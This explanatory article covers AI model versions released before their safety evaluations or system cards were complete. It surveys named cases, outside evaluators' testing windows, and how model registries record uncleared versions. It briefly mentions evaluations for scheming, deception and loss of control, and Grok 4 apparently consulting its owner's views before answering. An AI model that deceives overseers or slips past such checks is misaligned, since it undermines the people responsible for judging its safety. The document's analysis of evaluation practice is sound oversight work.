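# Tracking AI model versions released before their safety evaluations are complete

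## What is a conditional release, and what can be unfinished about it?

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and most large developers publish some account of the results. The tests take time, and developers sometimes release a model before the tests or the account are finished. In a conditional release, the developer puts a version of the model into use while specified tests or documents are outstanding, under written terms that set out what must be done afterwards. An early release without such terms is not conditional. The expression comes from quality management, the field concerned with how factories and service firms make sure they deliver what they promised, and is not established in AI.

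Suppose a company plans six safety evaluations for a new chat model. A safety evaluation is a test of what harmful things a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. By Monday 2 March, staff have finished four, which test whether the model refuses harmful requests, how easily users can talk it out of refusing, how much it helps with hacking, and whether it misleads users about its own work. Two are still running. One compares how well novices manage biology tasks with and without the model's help, and the other has the model work alone on long computer tasks. The company releases the model anyway because a competitor launched on Friday.

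The company released a model version, or snapshot, which is one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) with its own identifier, such as "model-2026-03-02". During training the company also saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages. The hacking test used a checkpoint from 13 February because nothing newer existed at the time. Most customers don't request a version by its identifier. Their software requests "model-latest", an alias that the company can move from one version to another. On Monday the company moves the alias to the new version, and customers who changed nothing get the new model. The company has half written the system card (also called a model card), which is the developer's published account of a model and its safety tests.

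In a record of testing, a product name is a poor substitute for a version identifier. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of how nine AI developers document changes to models already in service, distinguishes a family name such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchanging artifact. "GPT-5 passed" therefore doesn't specify which set of weights passed. The word "release" is also ambiguous. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as permission to proceed to the next stage of a process, in vocabulary reprinted by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). According to a note in ERA's *Release*, people who work with software often use the word to mean the version itself. A version can exist for weeks before anyone gives permission to use it.

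### Five kinds of incompleteness

"Released before testing was complete" can describe at least five situations, which people readily confuse and which need different records.

In the simplest case, the Monday one, tests are still running. The record needs the name of each outstanding test, the version under test, the start date, the due date and the person responsible. It also needs the result that would cause the company to withdraw the model. The company has to set that threshold before the result arrives, because people will judge a middling score more leniently once paying customers depend on the version. The start date shows whether a test has begun, since a launch announcement may describe a test as "still running" when nobody has started it.

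Tests on an earlier checkpoint are harder to spot, because the result is real and the test is marked as done. The company's hacking score comes from the weights of 13 February. Two more weeks of training may have made the model better at hacking or more willing to help with it, and the old score can't show whether they did. A published system card can mix results from the released version with results from other snapshots. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the dangerous-capability figures in that card are maxima across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Taking the maximum is a cautious way to estimate how bad things could get, but it doesn't measure the version that customers use. A record of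 this situation has to identify both the checkpoint tested and the version released, and list the training that came between them. It also has to include either a repeat of the most sensitive tests or a reason to expect the old results to carry over.

Sometimes the tests are done and only the publication is late. Suppose the last two evaluations had finished on the Sunday, with good results, but the system card needed another two weeks of editing. The company would know everything it had planned to know, but an outsider would see the same thing as if it had run no tests. This is why real releases with missing reports are so hard to classify. The most useful details are when each test ended, when the company finalized its internal report, and when it will publish. Without those dates, a card that appears three weeks after launch may describe tests from before the launch, after it, or both.

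Now suppose that in April the company adds a smaller, faster variant and relies on the parent model's results. No separate test is running or scheduled, so the variant's evaluation should be recorded as "none planned" rather than "pending". Relying on the parent may be reasonable if the difference is slight, but it is easy to assume that a difference is slight without checking. A host can serve the same weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power, a change known as quantization. Abraham and Bucknall found that one hosting company, Together AI, disclosed the precision at which it served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while another, Groq, did not. A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the model's standing instructions or the classifiers that screen its input and output. Six of the nine developers in the survey already publish safety comparisons between variants that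 they released at the same time. Where a developer does not test a variant separately, the record should name the parent, list every difference, give the argument for inheriting the results, and name whoever accepted that argument.

In the last situation, a test is finished but its question is still open. For example, 11 of 20 novices in the biology study might succeed with the model's help, and 7 of 20 without it. The success rates would be 55% and 35%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The usual 95% interval around that difference runs from about −10 to +50 points, so the data are consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal. A database that only records tests as "done" or "not done" would list this study as "done". An honest record would include the result with its uncertainty, the threshold the company had set, and the next step, which might be a larger study or a decision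 to treat the model as though it had failed.

A single launch can be in all five conditions at once, so status has to be recorded for each test of each version. A single label for the whole model will be wrong for at least one test.

### The factory rule

The quality-management precedent is a rule about using parts before they are inspected. Suppose a manufacturer receives bolts that take three days to inspect, but its assembly line needs them today. ISO's *Quality systems* (1994), the second edition of the standard known as ISO 9001, generally forbade the use of incoming goods before inspection. Clause 4.10.2.3 made an exception for urgent production. The manufacturer could use the bolts if it identified and recorded them to permit "immediate recall and replacement in the event of nonconformity". The next clause extended the exception to half-built products and called it positive recall.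 The inspection still had to take place. Quality engineers today use the term for the general rule that anyone who uses something before inspection must be able to locate and retrieve it.

The exception did not cover shipping finished products. Under clause 4.10.4, no finished product could ship until every specified check was complete and the associated documentation was "available and authorized". The documentation had to exist and be approved, but it did not have to be published. A company with a half-written test report therefore could not ship, even if every test was done.

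The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew the same line for medical devices. It had proposed banning all use of incoming parts before verification, but manufacturers objected that urgent use should be allowed if they could trace and replace the parts. In the preamble to its *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), the FDA agreed in part and dropped the ban, on the understanding that manufacturers kept control of unapproved items and could retrieve any product containing them before distribution. Such product could go into production, but "it cannot be distributed prior to verification", and the FDA refused to let manufacturers use an urgent-use provision to bypass final acceptance.

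The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) replaced that rule on 2 February 2026 and requires US device makers to follow ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for medical devices. The release requirement is similar. Clause 8.2.6 of ISO 13485 forbids release and delivery until the manufacturer has completed its planned and documented arrangements, and requires a record of who authorized the release. The aerospace standard *AS9100 Rev D* keeps an exception like the older one, allowing a firm to put purchased parts into production while verification is pending if it identifies and records them. *8.5.1 Control of Production and Service Provision* has a similar provision for parts that move to later production steps before all their measurements are complete.

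ISO 9001 itself has become less strict. Clause 8.6 of the 2015 edition still requires planned checks before delivery, but Advisera, a firm that sells guidance on ISO standards, explains that a supplier may deliver with actions still open if the right person approves it. This is the closest of these rules to what AI developers do, because the product reaches the customer unfinished. In Advisera's example, though, the customer will perform the final test after delivery and so knows that a test remains, while nobody has told the users in the Monday case anything. ISO scheduled a new edition for 16 September 2026, and Brunato, in *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026*, expects certified organisations to have about three years to move to it.

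Quality managers distinguish a conditional release from a concession, which ERA's *Concession* defines as permission to use or release something that does not conform to its requirements, usually in limited quantity or for a limited time, and for a specific use. A concession covers a known defect, while a conditional release happens before anyone knows whether there is one. If the biology study finds a problem and the company keeps the model available anyway, the conditional release is over and the company has granted itself a concession, which should require a new decision and signature. The FDA had seen manufacturers talk themselves into such decisions and ship defective devices as a result, so it asked for a justification based on scientific evidence and warned that concessions should "not become accepted practice". ERA's *Deviation permit* describes a permission given before the product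 exists, and a decision in advance not to test a planned variant looks more like that than like a delay.

Food companies have written candidly about what happens to such rules under pressure. Many run a "positive release" programme, in which nothing ships until staff have completed and reviewed every check. According to Food Safety Magazine's *The Importance of a Positive Release Program*, some add a protocol for shipping before all the records are in, usually because marketing insists. The article describes a plant where the heads of quality, distribution and production disliked the protocol and got a clause added that required all three of their signatures, and whenever marketing asked for an early release, one of the three could not be found.

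### What changes when the product reaches users

The 1994 exception depended on the machines still being in the factory when the inspection result arrived. If the bolts fail inspection on Thursday, the manufacturer pulls the half-built machines off the line and loses some labour, but no customer has used them. In the Monday case, users have the model as soon as it is released, so they have already had weeks of answers from it when the biology result arrives. Withdrawing the version then prevents further answers but doesn't take back the ones users already have.

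Under the 1994 standard, the Monday launch is a dispatch with checks outstanding, not a positive recall. ISO prohibited such dispatches, and the FDA declined to permit them. AI developers can still follow the old rule's procedure (identify what was released, record it, and be able to get it back), but they cannot cite the rule as permission to launch with checks outstanding. The 2015 rule does permit this if somebody approves it. How much that approval is worth depends on who gives it, and in the Monday case it is the company that wanted to launch.

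A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, is in one respect easier to recall than a shipped bolt, because the developer knows where every copy is and can point the alias back to the previous version (a rollback). Recall is harder when other companies also host the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A safety recall would hopefully be faster than this ordinary retirement, but a recall plan that covered only the developer's own servers would have missed the customers on Bedrock. Weights that users have downloaded cannot be recalled. Internal deployment, where only the developer's own staff and systems use the model, is the closest AI equivalent to keeping a product on the factory floor.

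The comparison with bolts is weak in another way. An inspector checks whether a batch matches a known specification, while a safety evaluation is closer to what ISO called design validation, where the doubt is about the design itself. Under the 1994 text, firms normally validate the final product, may need to validate earlier stages as well, and must have authorized staff review and approve any design change before it takes effect. Applied to AI, the last requirement would mean that someone reviews the two weeks of training between the 13 February checkpoint and the launch. Software makers have neglected this kind of check before. The FDA cited a study of software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991 in which design errors accounted for over 90% of the device failures, generally because the manufacturer had not validated the software before routine production. A fault in a model version is also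 present for every user the alias sends to that version, while a bad batch of bolts affects only the machines that contain them.

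## Which models came out before their tests or reports were complete?

Most of what the public knows about early releases concerns missing documents. Since early 2025, journalists and researchers have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of launching models whose safety reports were late, missing or incomplete. In three of the best-known cases, the developer or one of its advisers replied that the company had run tests, and a late report doesn't prove that it hadn't.

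The table covers those cases and several newer ones. It gives each date only as exactly as a source supports it.

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Gap | What was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Publication; OpenAI reports that it tested before launch |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | About three weeks | Publication; Google reports that it tested before launch |
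| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No end date | No separate card; extent of testing unknown |
| xAI Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | Open on that date | No card; an adviser reports tests but no results |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | No end date | Variant without separate published tests |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own; GPT-5.4 Thinking had a card at launch | No end date | Variant without separate published tests |
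| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | May 2026, no day given | 0 to 12 days | Most dangerous-capability findings inherited from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | June, July and 3 September 2026 | System cards without the promised risk tiers | Tiers still missing on 14 September 2026 | Part of the promised assessment |

### Late reports

Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web at length and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced it on 2 February 2025, and at first only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. OpenAI released it without a system card. In *We're in Deep Research* (2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this strongly against the spirit of the pledges AI companies had made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The policy researcher Miles Brundage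 regretted that OpenAI had not even briefly discussed red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

On 3 February, OpenAI added an answer about safety testing to its launch post for deep research, which is preserved in a forum copy titled *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT*. It said it had tested the early version of o3 that powers the tool, rated it Medium risk, and run extra tests on web browsing. It also said it would continue testing during the limited release and publish a system card when it opened the tool to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI published the card as promised. The card is dated 25 February, and Willison (2025) noted the rollout to Plus users on the same day.

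Deep Research comes closest to a conditional release among the cases in the table. OpenAI named the outstanding document, limited the tool to a smaller group of users, and tied the next expansion to the document's publication. But it stated these terms a day after launch and gave no due date. OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had done the tests before the Pro launch. Its summary of the card lists a Medium rating in all four risk categories, and under the company's rules at the time a rating above Medium would have barred deployment. The ratings match the one announced on 3 February, which is consistent with the tests having been finished in time, but OpenAI is the only source for both.

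Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, Fortune, 9 April 2025). In July 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, and that these reports would include the safety evaluations conducted. A Google spokesperson told the reporters on 2 April that the company had carried out "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations" before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

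The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card appeared about three weeks after launch and was six pages long. Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It said the model was still a "preview" and that a fuller technical report would follow when the final version became generally available. By then, Google was also offering the preview widely to US college students, so it was not limited to a small group of users.

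Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the late and thin card. Google might not have finished testing when it released the model, and might still not have finished. Or it might have finished, but now be holding back results until a model reached all of its users. The card omitted detailed red-teaming results, which fits either explanation. Google's statement contradicts the first only if "assurance evaluations" means every test the company had planned, which the spokesperson did not say. The statement would still be true if Google had run several tests before launch and left others until afterwards.

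Google has since published longer documents. It issued the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, separately from the model card, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on independent outside testing. Both reports are dated only by month, so their dates don't show whether they came out with the models or after them.

### Releases without a report

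OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and had never promised one. A spokesperson quoted in *Lacking AI Safety Net Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card. Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* gives the launch date as Monday 14 April 2025. It is not a strong source, but the date fits with Kahn and Nolan, who three days later described the model as newly released.

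That answer has some merit, because the White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, and OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But a model can be behind the frontier and still be riskier than the last one its developer assessed. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would consider the model unsafe to release. People outside the company don't know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. In the terms of the Monday example, GPT-4.1's public report belongs under "none planned", and its test status should be blank rather than "not done".

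The public knows even less about xAI's Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July 2025 that xAI had released the model without a system card and had not answered questions about whether one existed or would follow. xAI had not joined the White House pledge, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which include disclosing what a model can do and being open about risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results.

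If Hendrycks is right, the charge that xAI tested nothing is wrong. His statement does not specify which tests xAI ran, on which version, when, or with what results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic (a competitor), asked whether xAI had done the tests properly and whether the results called for extra safeguards. He also pointed to behaviour that users had found, such as Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this behaviour and changed the model's prompts to stop it. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do, so they might not have caught this tendency. xAI did publish material on a successor, Grok 4.1. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed that material and found it concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

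### Variants that rely on another model's tests

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive option for difficult tasks. The system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In Mahajan and a co-author (2026), *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, two researchers argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work, including biological research, and that they could find no published safety test of it. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art".)

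They had found the problem by accident. While preparing a different evaluation, they ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost $6,000. The Pro version did noticeably better. On the questions about reading scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for an official result to compare with theirs, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, had no system card of its own either. They guessed that for about two months, until Opus 4.6 appeared, the strongest available system for biology tasks that could be used for good or harm had no public safety evaluation.

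A correction later added to the post weakens its title. Pro is probably the Thinking model with scaffolding, which is software around a model that directs how it works, rather than a separate model. Here the scaffolding would make the model attempt a problem several times and pick the best attempt. The practice also goes back at least to o3-pro. A commenter on the post referred to what OpenAI had written about o3-pro and gave his understanding of the company's reasoning, which was that a model safe enough to release should be safe with any scaffolding, because a malicious user could build some too.

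This argument works only if OpenAI tests the underlying model with scaffolding at least as good as its own. OpenAI once treated the difference as important. In a passage of the GPT-5 system card that Mahajan and the co-author quote, OpenAI said it measured the Pro version's performance on biological tests because repeated attempts can raise scores and because the Thinking model was already near the company's High threshold, where a modest gain can change the classification. The two writers couldn't tell whether OpenAI should have done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, or whether it had done so privately. They said they would bet significant money that OpenAI had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking, though their willingness to bet isn't evidence of that. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI screens requests for help with weapons.

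OpenAI may have changed its practice soon afterwards. According to 4o4 AI's *GPT-5.5 system card*, a secondary summary, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 also covers the evaluation of GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists addenda to existing cards, including one to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Google openly relies on inherited results. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, according to Southern (2026) in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*. (Gemini 3.5 Pro isn't one of these cases because Google still hadn't released it in mid-July.) On 20 May, the newsletter author handyai complained in *Model Drop* that Flash had no model card. The card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), is dated only "May 2026". If handyai was right, Google published the card between one and twelve days after launch, but handyai may have missed it.

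Google DeepMind says in the card that it evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro for severe risks because that was its most generally capable model, and that 3.1 Pro reached none of the company's danger thresholds. It reports that 3.5 Flash has no meaningful new capabilities relevant to those risks, and concludes that 3.5 Flash is unlikely to reach the thresholds either. Google did test 3.5 Flash separately for hacking, because earlier Gemini 3 models had come close enough to the cyber threshold to set off an alert. It found 3.5 Flash below that threshold.

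Readers can at least examine Google's argument that Gemini 3.1 Pro sets an upper limit on the risks of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the card's own benchmark results make it less reassuring. 3.5 Flash scores below 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge (40.2% against 44.4%), and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (72.1% against 77.1%). It scores higher on work done step by step with tools, including coding in a terminal (76.2% against 70.3%), multi-step workflows (83.6% against 78.2%), and financial analysis (57.9% against 43.0%). So 3.1 Pro is a reasonable upper limit for risks that depend on knowledge, but a worse one for risks that depend on working autonomously, such as hacking and automated machine-learning research. Google tested for hacking, but the card describes no separate test for automated machine-learning research, which Google's framework also covers.

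Google DeepMind's card of 26 August 2026 for a group of Gemini 3.5 audio models similarly bases its safety assessment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026). Relying on other models in this way is much easier to accept for models that translate and transcribe speech.

### Missing risk tiers

The most recent dispute involves models that did have system cards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction). According to the Midas Project, OpenAI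 then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning a tier in any category.

OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it complied with the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. It said that its older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest class for hacking.

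For hacking, mostly just the label is missing, since a reader can work out roughly which tier Astra would fall into. Loss of control is a more serious omission because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, so no other rating can stand in for the missing tier. The same may be true of harmful manipulation. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and unless the company has put it back, nothing there corresponds to the manipulation tier. OpenAI may still have run relevant tests, but it had promised to report a conclusion for each category and had not published any by 14 September.

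### How long did outside evaluators have?

Some developers give outside organisations access to a model before launch, and the length of that access is one of the few facts about testing that someone other than the developer can confirm. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of published figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, but advises readers who need verified figures to check the originals.

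The evaluators are METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. The figures in the weekday column are converted from the published periods for comparison with official guidance, which uses business days.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Published period | Weekdays | Version tested, where given |
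|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 to 7 | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | First checkpoint on 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most | Early snapshot |
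| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | First checkpoint on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | Two pre-release checkpoints |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. All the periods in the table are shorter than that. UK AISI had three business days for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had 15 for GPT-5.

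GPT-5 reaches 20 weekdays if the count runs from 10 July, when METR received its first checkpoint, to 7 August, when OpenAI released the model. However, METR describes its evaluation as taking three weeks and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release. It is also unclear whether "days" in these documents means calendar days or working days. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days while METR gives three weeks, and the two agree if OpenAI was counting working days. If OpenAI counted the same way for GPT-4.5, METR had seven working days with that model rather than five.

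The 20-day figure is also not a fair test of every entry. Several of the evaluations took place before the Code existed. The figure applies to "most" methods, so some may be quicker, and running an existing set of biology questions takes less time than designing new experiments. A developer's own staff may also have been testing for much longer. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 were only part of the testing. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that it had conducted extensive safety evaluations before deployment and found no significant increase in risk over existing models. However, miclchen warns that access seven days before launch doesn't mean seven days of evaluation, since an evaluator may spend some of the time on setup or have to report early.

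Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a short testing period can prevent a formal assessment. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against the people in charge of them, received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment, as Anthropic disclosed in the system card. Listing Apollo among the organisations that had evaluated the model would therefore be misleading. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did test Opus 4.6, the US body in a one-week window.

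On 22 September 2025, a week before launch, UK AISI received a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate. Anthropic acknowledged the "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround".

OpenAI used to allow more time for outside testing. It began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and red teamers worked on GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its release on 13 May 2024. Most of this work was people probing a model by hand, so it is only loosely comparable to METR's structured tests. OpenAI dates the GPT-4o red teaming from early March to late June 2024, which means outside testing continued for about six weeks after the public received the model. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the later red teamers had the released version or newer snapshots.

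### What a test on an earlier checkpoint shows

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Outside evaluators often have to test early versions because the final weights may not exist until shortly before launch. How well their results apply to the released version depends on what they tested for and what they found.

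If a checkpoint shows a dangerous ability in testing, such as hacking, the released version probably has it too, because further training rarely removes an ability unless the developer sets out to remove it. The remaining training may also add an ability that the checkpoint lacked, so a reassuring early result is a less reliable guide to the released version than a worrying one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to cite an early test as grounds for release, since they would be relying on a reassuring result.

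Behaviour tests are less predictable, since the final model may do better or worse than an early checkpoint. Developers often do much of their work on refusals and honesty late in training, so an early checkpoint may comply with harmful requests that the final version refuses. Late training can also make a model more eager to please, and so easier to persuade. An evaluator who measures refusals on an early version therefore learns little about the final one.

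Testing two checkpoints is better than testing one, because the evaluator can see whether the score is changing. Suppose the first checkpoint solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks and a second, a week of training later, solves 16. The developer has set its threshold at 20 and will train for one more week before launch. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, the released version will solve exactly 20, although both checkpoints scored below the threshold. But scores from only 40 tasks are noisy. If the two runs are independent, the 95% interval around the rise of 10 percentage points runs from about −11 to +31, so there may have been no real rise. The two scores therefore can't show whether the released version is over the threshold. Running the same 40 tasks on the final weights would measure the released version directly, though with an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way.

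The kind of training done between the tested version and the released one also matters. A biology result will probably still hold if the developer only adjusted the tone of the answers, but a hacking result probably won't if the developer added weeks of practice at long computer tasks. An outside evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's account of the training, because the developer holds the records.

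Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, notes that some developers ran their final safety evaluations on the version they released. For others the entry is "Not Mentioned", which means that readers of their reports can't tell whether they did.

### What remains unknown

Nobody has published a complete count of early releases. The cases above came to light because they involved well-known models and somebody noticed a missing document. GPT-5.2 Pro had been out for nearly three months before two researchers wrote about it. A developer that publishes a polished card on launch day attracts no such attention, even if it finishes testing a week later.

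The nearest thing to a systematic count covers China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found specific safety results tied to a named model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. It did not count general assurances that a company had tested for safety. Nine of the 31, or 1.1% of all the releases reviewed, had results available by launch. The other 22 were released before their results were published.

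Those percentages cover only published safety information. SemiAnalysis found none for 813 releases, but the companies may have tested some of them privately. The total also counts every release equally, although a minor update to a small model needs a biology test less than a new flagship does. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US companies, so its count can't show that Chinese developers test less. It did find that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests across hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks. Minor updates are less of a problem for that finding, which covers only frontier models.

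Undisclosed testing makes the Western cases hard to judge too. OpenAI may have run its full set of tests on GPT-4.1, and xAI may have a thorough internal report on Grok 4. A developer with an excellent card may equally have left out a test that it didn't finish. Mamirov and colleagues also found that developers rarely update documentation after major capability updates or changes in training, so a card that was complete on launch day may describe a model that has since changed.

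The testing periods have a similar bias, because miclchen included only models with a published or approximate duration. Many others had outside evaluations of undisclosed length. A company that publishes a three-day window may therefore treat evaluators no worse than one that publishes nothing. When Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American government institutes, Google didn't answer in its statement. The compilation's only Google entry is the February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside testers could use for "a number of weeks".

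## How can a pipeline record that a version is in use but not yet cleared?

A model registry is a database in which a team records its model versions, where each one came from, and whether anyone may deploy it. In the Monday example, the registry should show engineers that the new version is serving customers, which safety evaluations are outstanding, and what the company will do if one goes badly. Ordinary registry software can hold this information, but its standard statuses don't cover a version that is in use before it is cleared, so the team has to add its own.

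Frontier AI developers disclose little about their internal registries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or model cards, but not the databases and deployment rules behind them. The registries with public documentation are general products, such as MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine-learning models; the platform of the data company Databricks, which extends MLflow's registry; and SageMaker, the machine-learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). MLflow's examples involve revenue forecasts and small statistical models, and a company that trains large language models may well use something different.

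### How a version gets a number, a status and users

In MLflow, a team first creates a registered model, a named container such as "chat-model". Each time someone adds a trained model under that name, MLflow creates a version with the next number. Suppose the Monday company's new version is number 12. MLflow can link it to the training run that produced it, so an engineer can later look up how the company trained it.

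The team then tests version 12 and records its progress in a tag, a label whose name and value the team chooses. In MLflow's suggested scheme, the team tags a version under test as `validation_status:pending` and changes the tag to `validation_status:approved` when it clears the version for deployment.

Customers' software usually loads the model version through an alias, such as "champion" in MLflow's examples. After an engineer moves the alias from version 11 to version 12, programs that use it get version 12 the next time they load the model.

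MLflow's overview still mentions fixed stages such as Staging and Production, but its detailed guide organizes deployment with aliases and tags. These work better for a conditional release, because the "Production" label means both that a version is in use and that somebody thought it good enough to use. With a tag for test status and an alias for the version receiving traffic, a team can record that version 12 is live while its tests are pending.

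Some labels can be mistaken for safety approvals. According to Databricks' *Model Alias*, a new version starts as `PENDING_REGISTRATION` and becomes `READY` once its files have arrived and the registration is final. Databricks loads and serves only `READY` versions, but the check is for complete files, so a version that had failed every safety evaluation would still be `READY`. An example in MLflow's guide shows two `READY` versions of a model, one in Production and one in no stage.

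### Which statuses control deployment

A tag in MLflow labels a version but does not control whether it is served. MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* gives a command that serves whichever version the "champion" alias points to, and the command does not check the validation tag. If an engineer moves the alias to a version tagged "pending", customers get that version. The guide also shows how to delete a tag, so a missing tag might mean that nobody has tested the version or that somebody removed the result. A team that wants the tag to control releases has to write its own release gate, a check that a version must pass before it goes to the next group of users. The gate should block any version that has no validation tag.

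Teams can also restrict who moves the alias. On Databricks, only an administrator or the registered model's owner can do so, and the owner needs some further permissions. The request contains only the alias and the number of the version it should point to. Databricks does not check whether the tests are finished, so the owner, who may be the person most eager to launch, can move the alias before they are.

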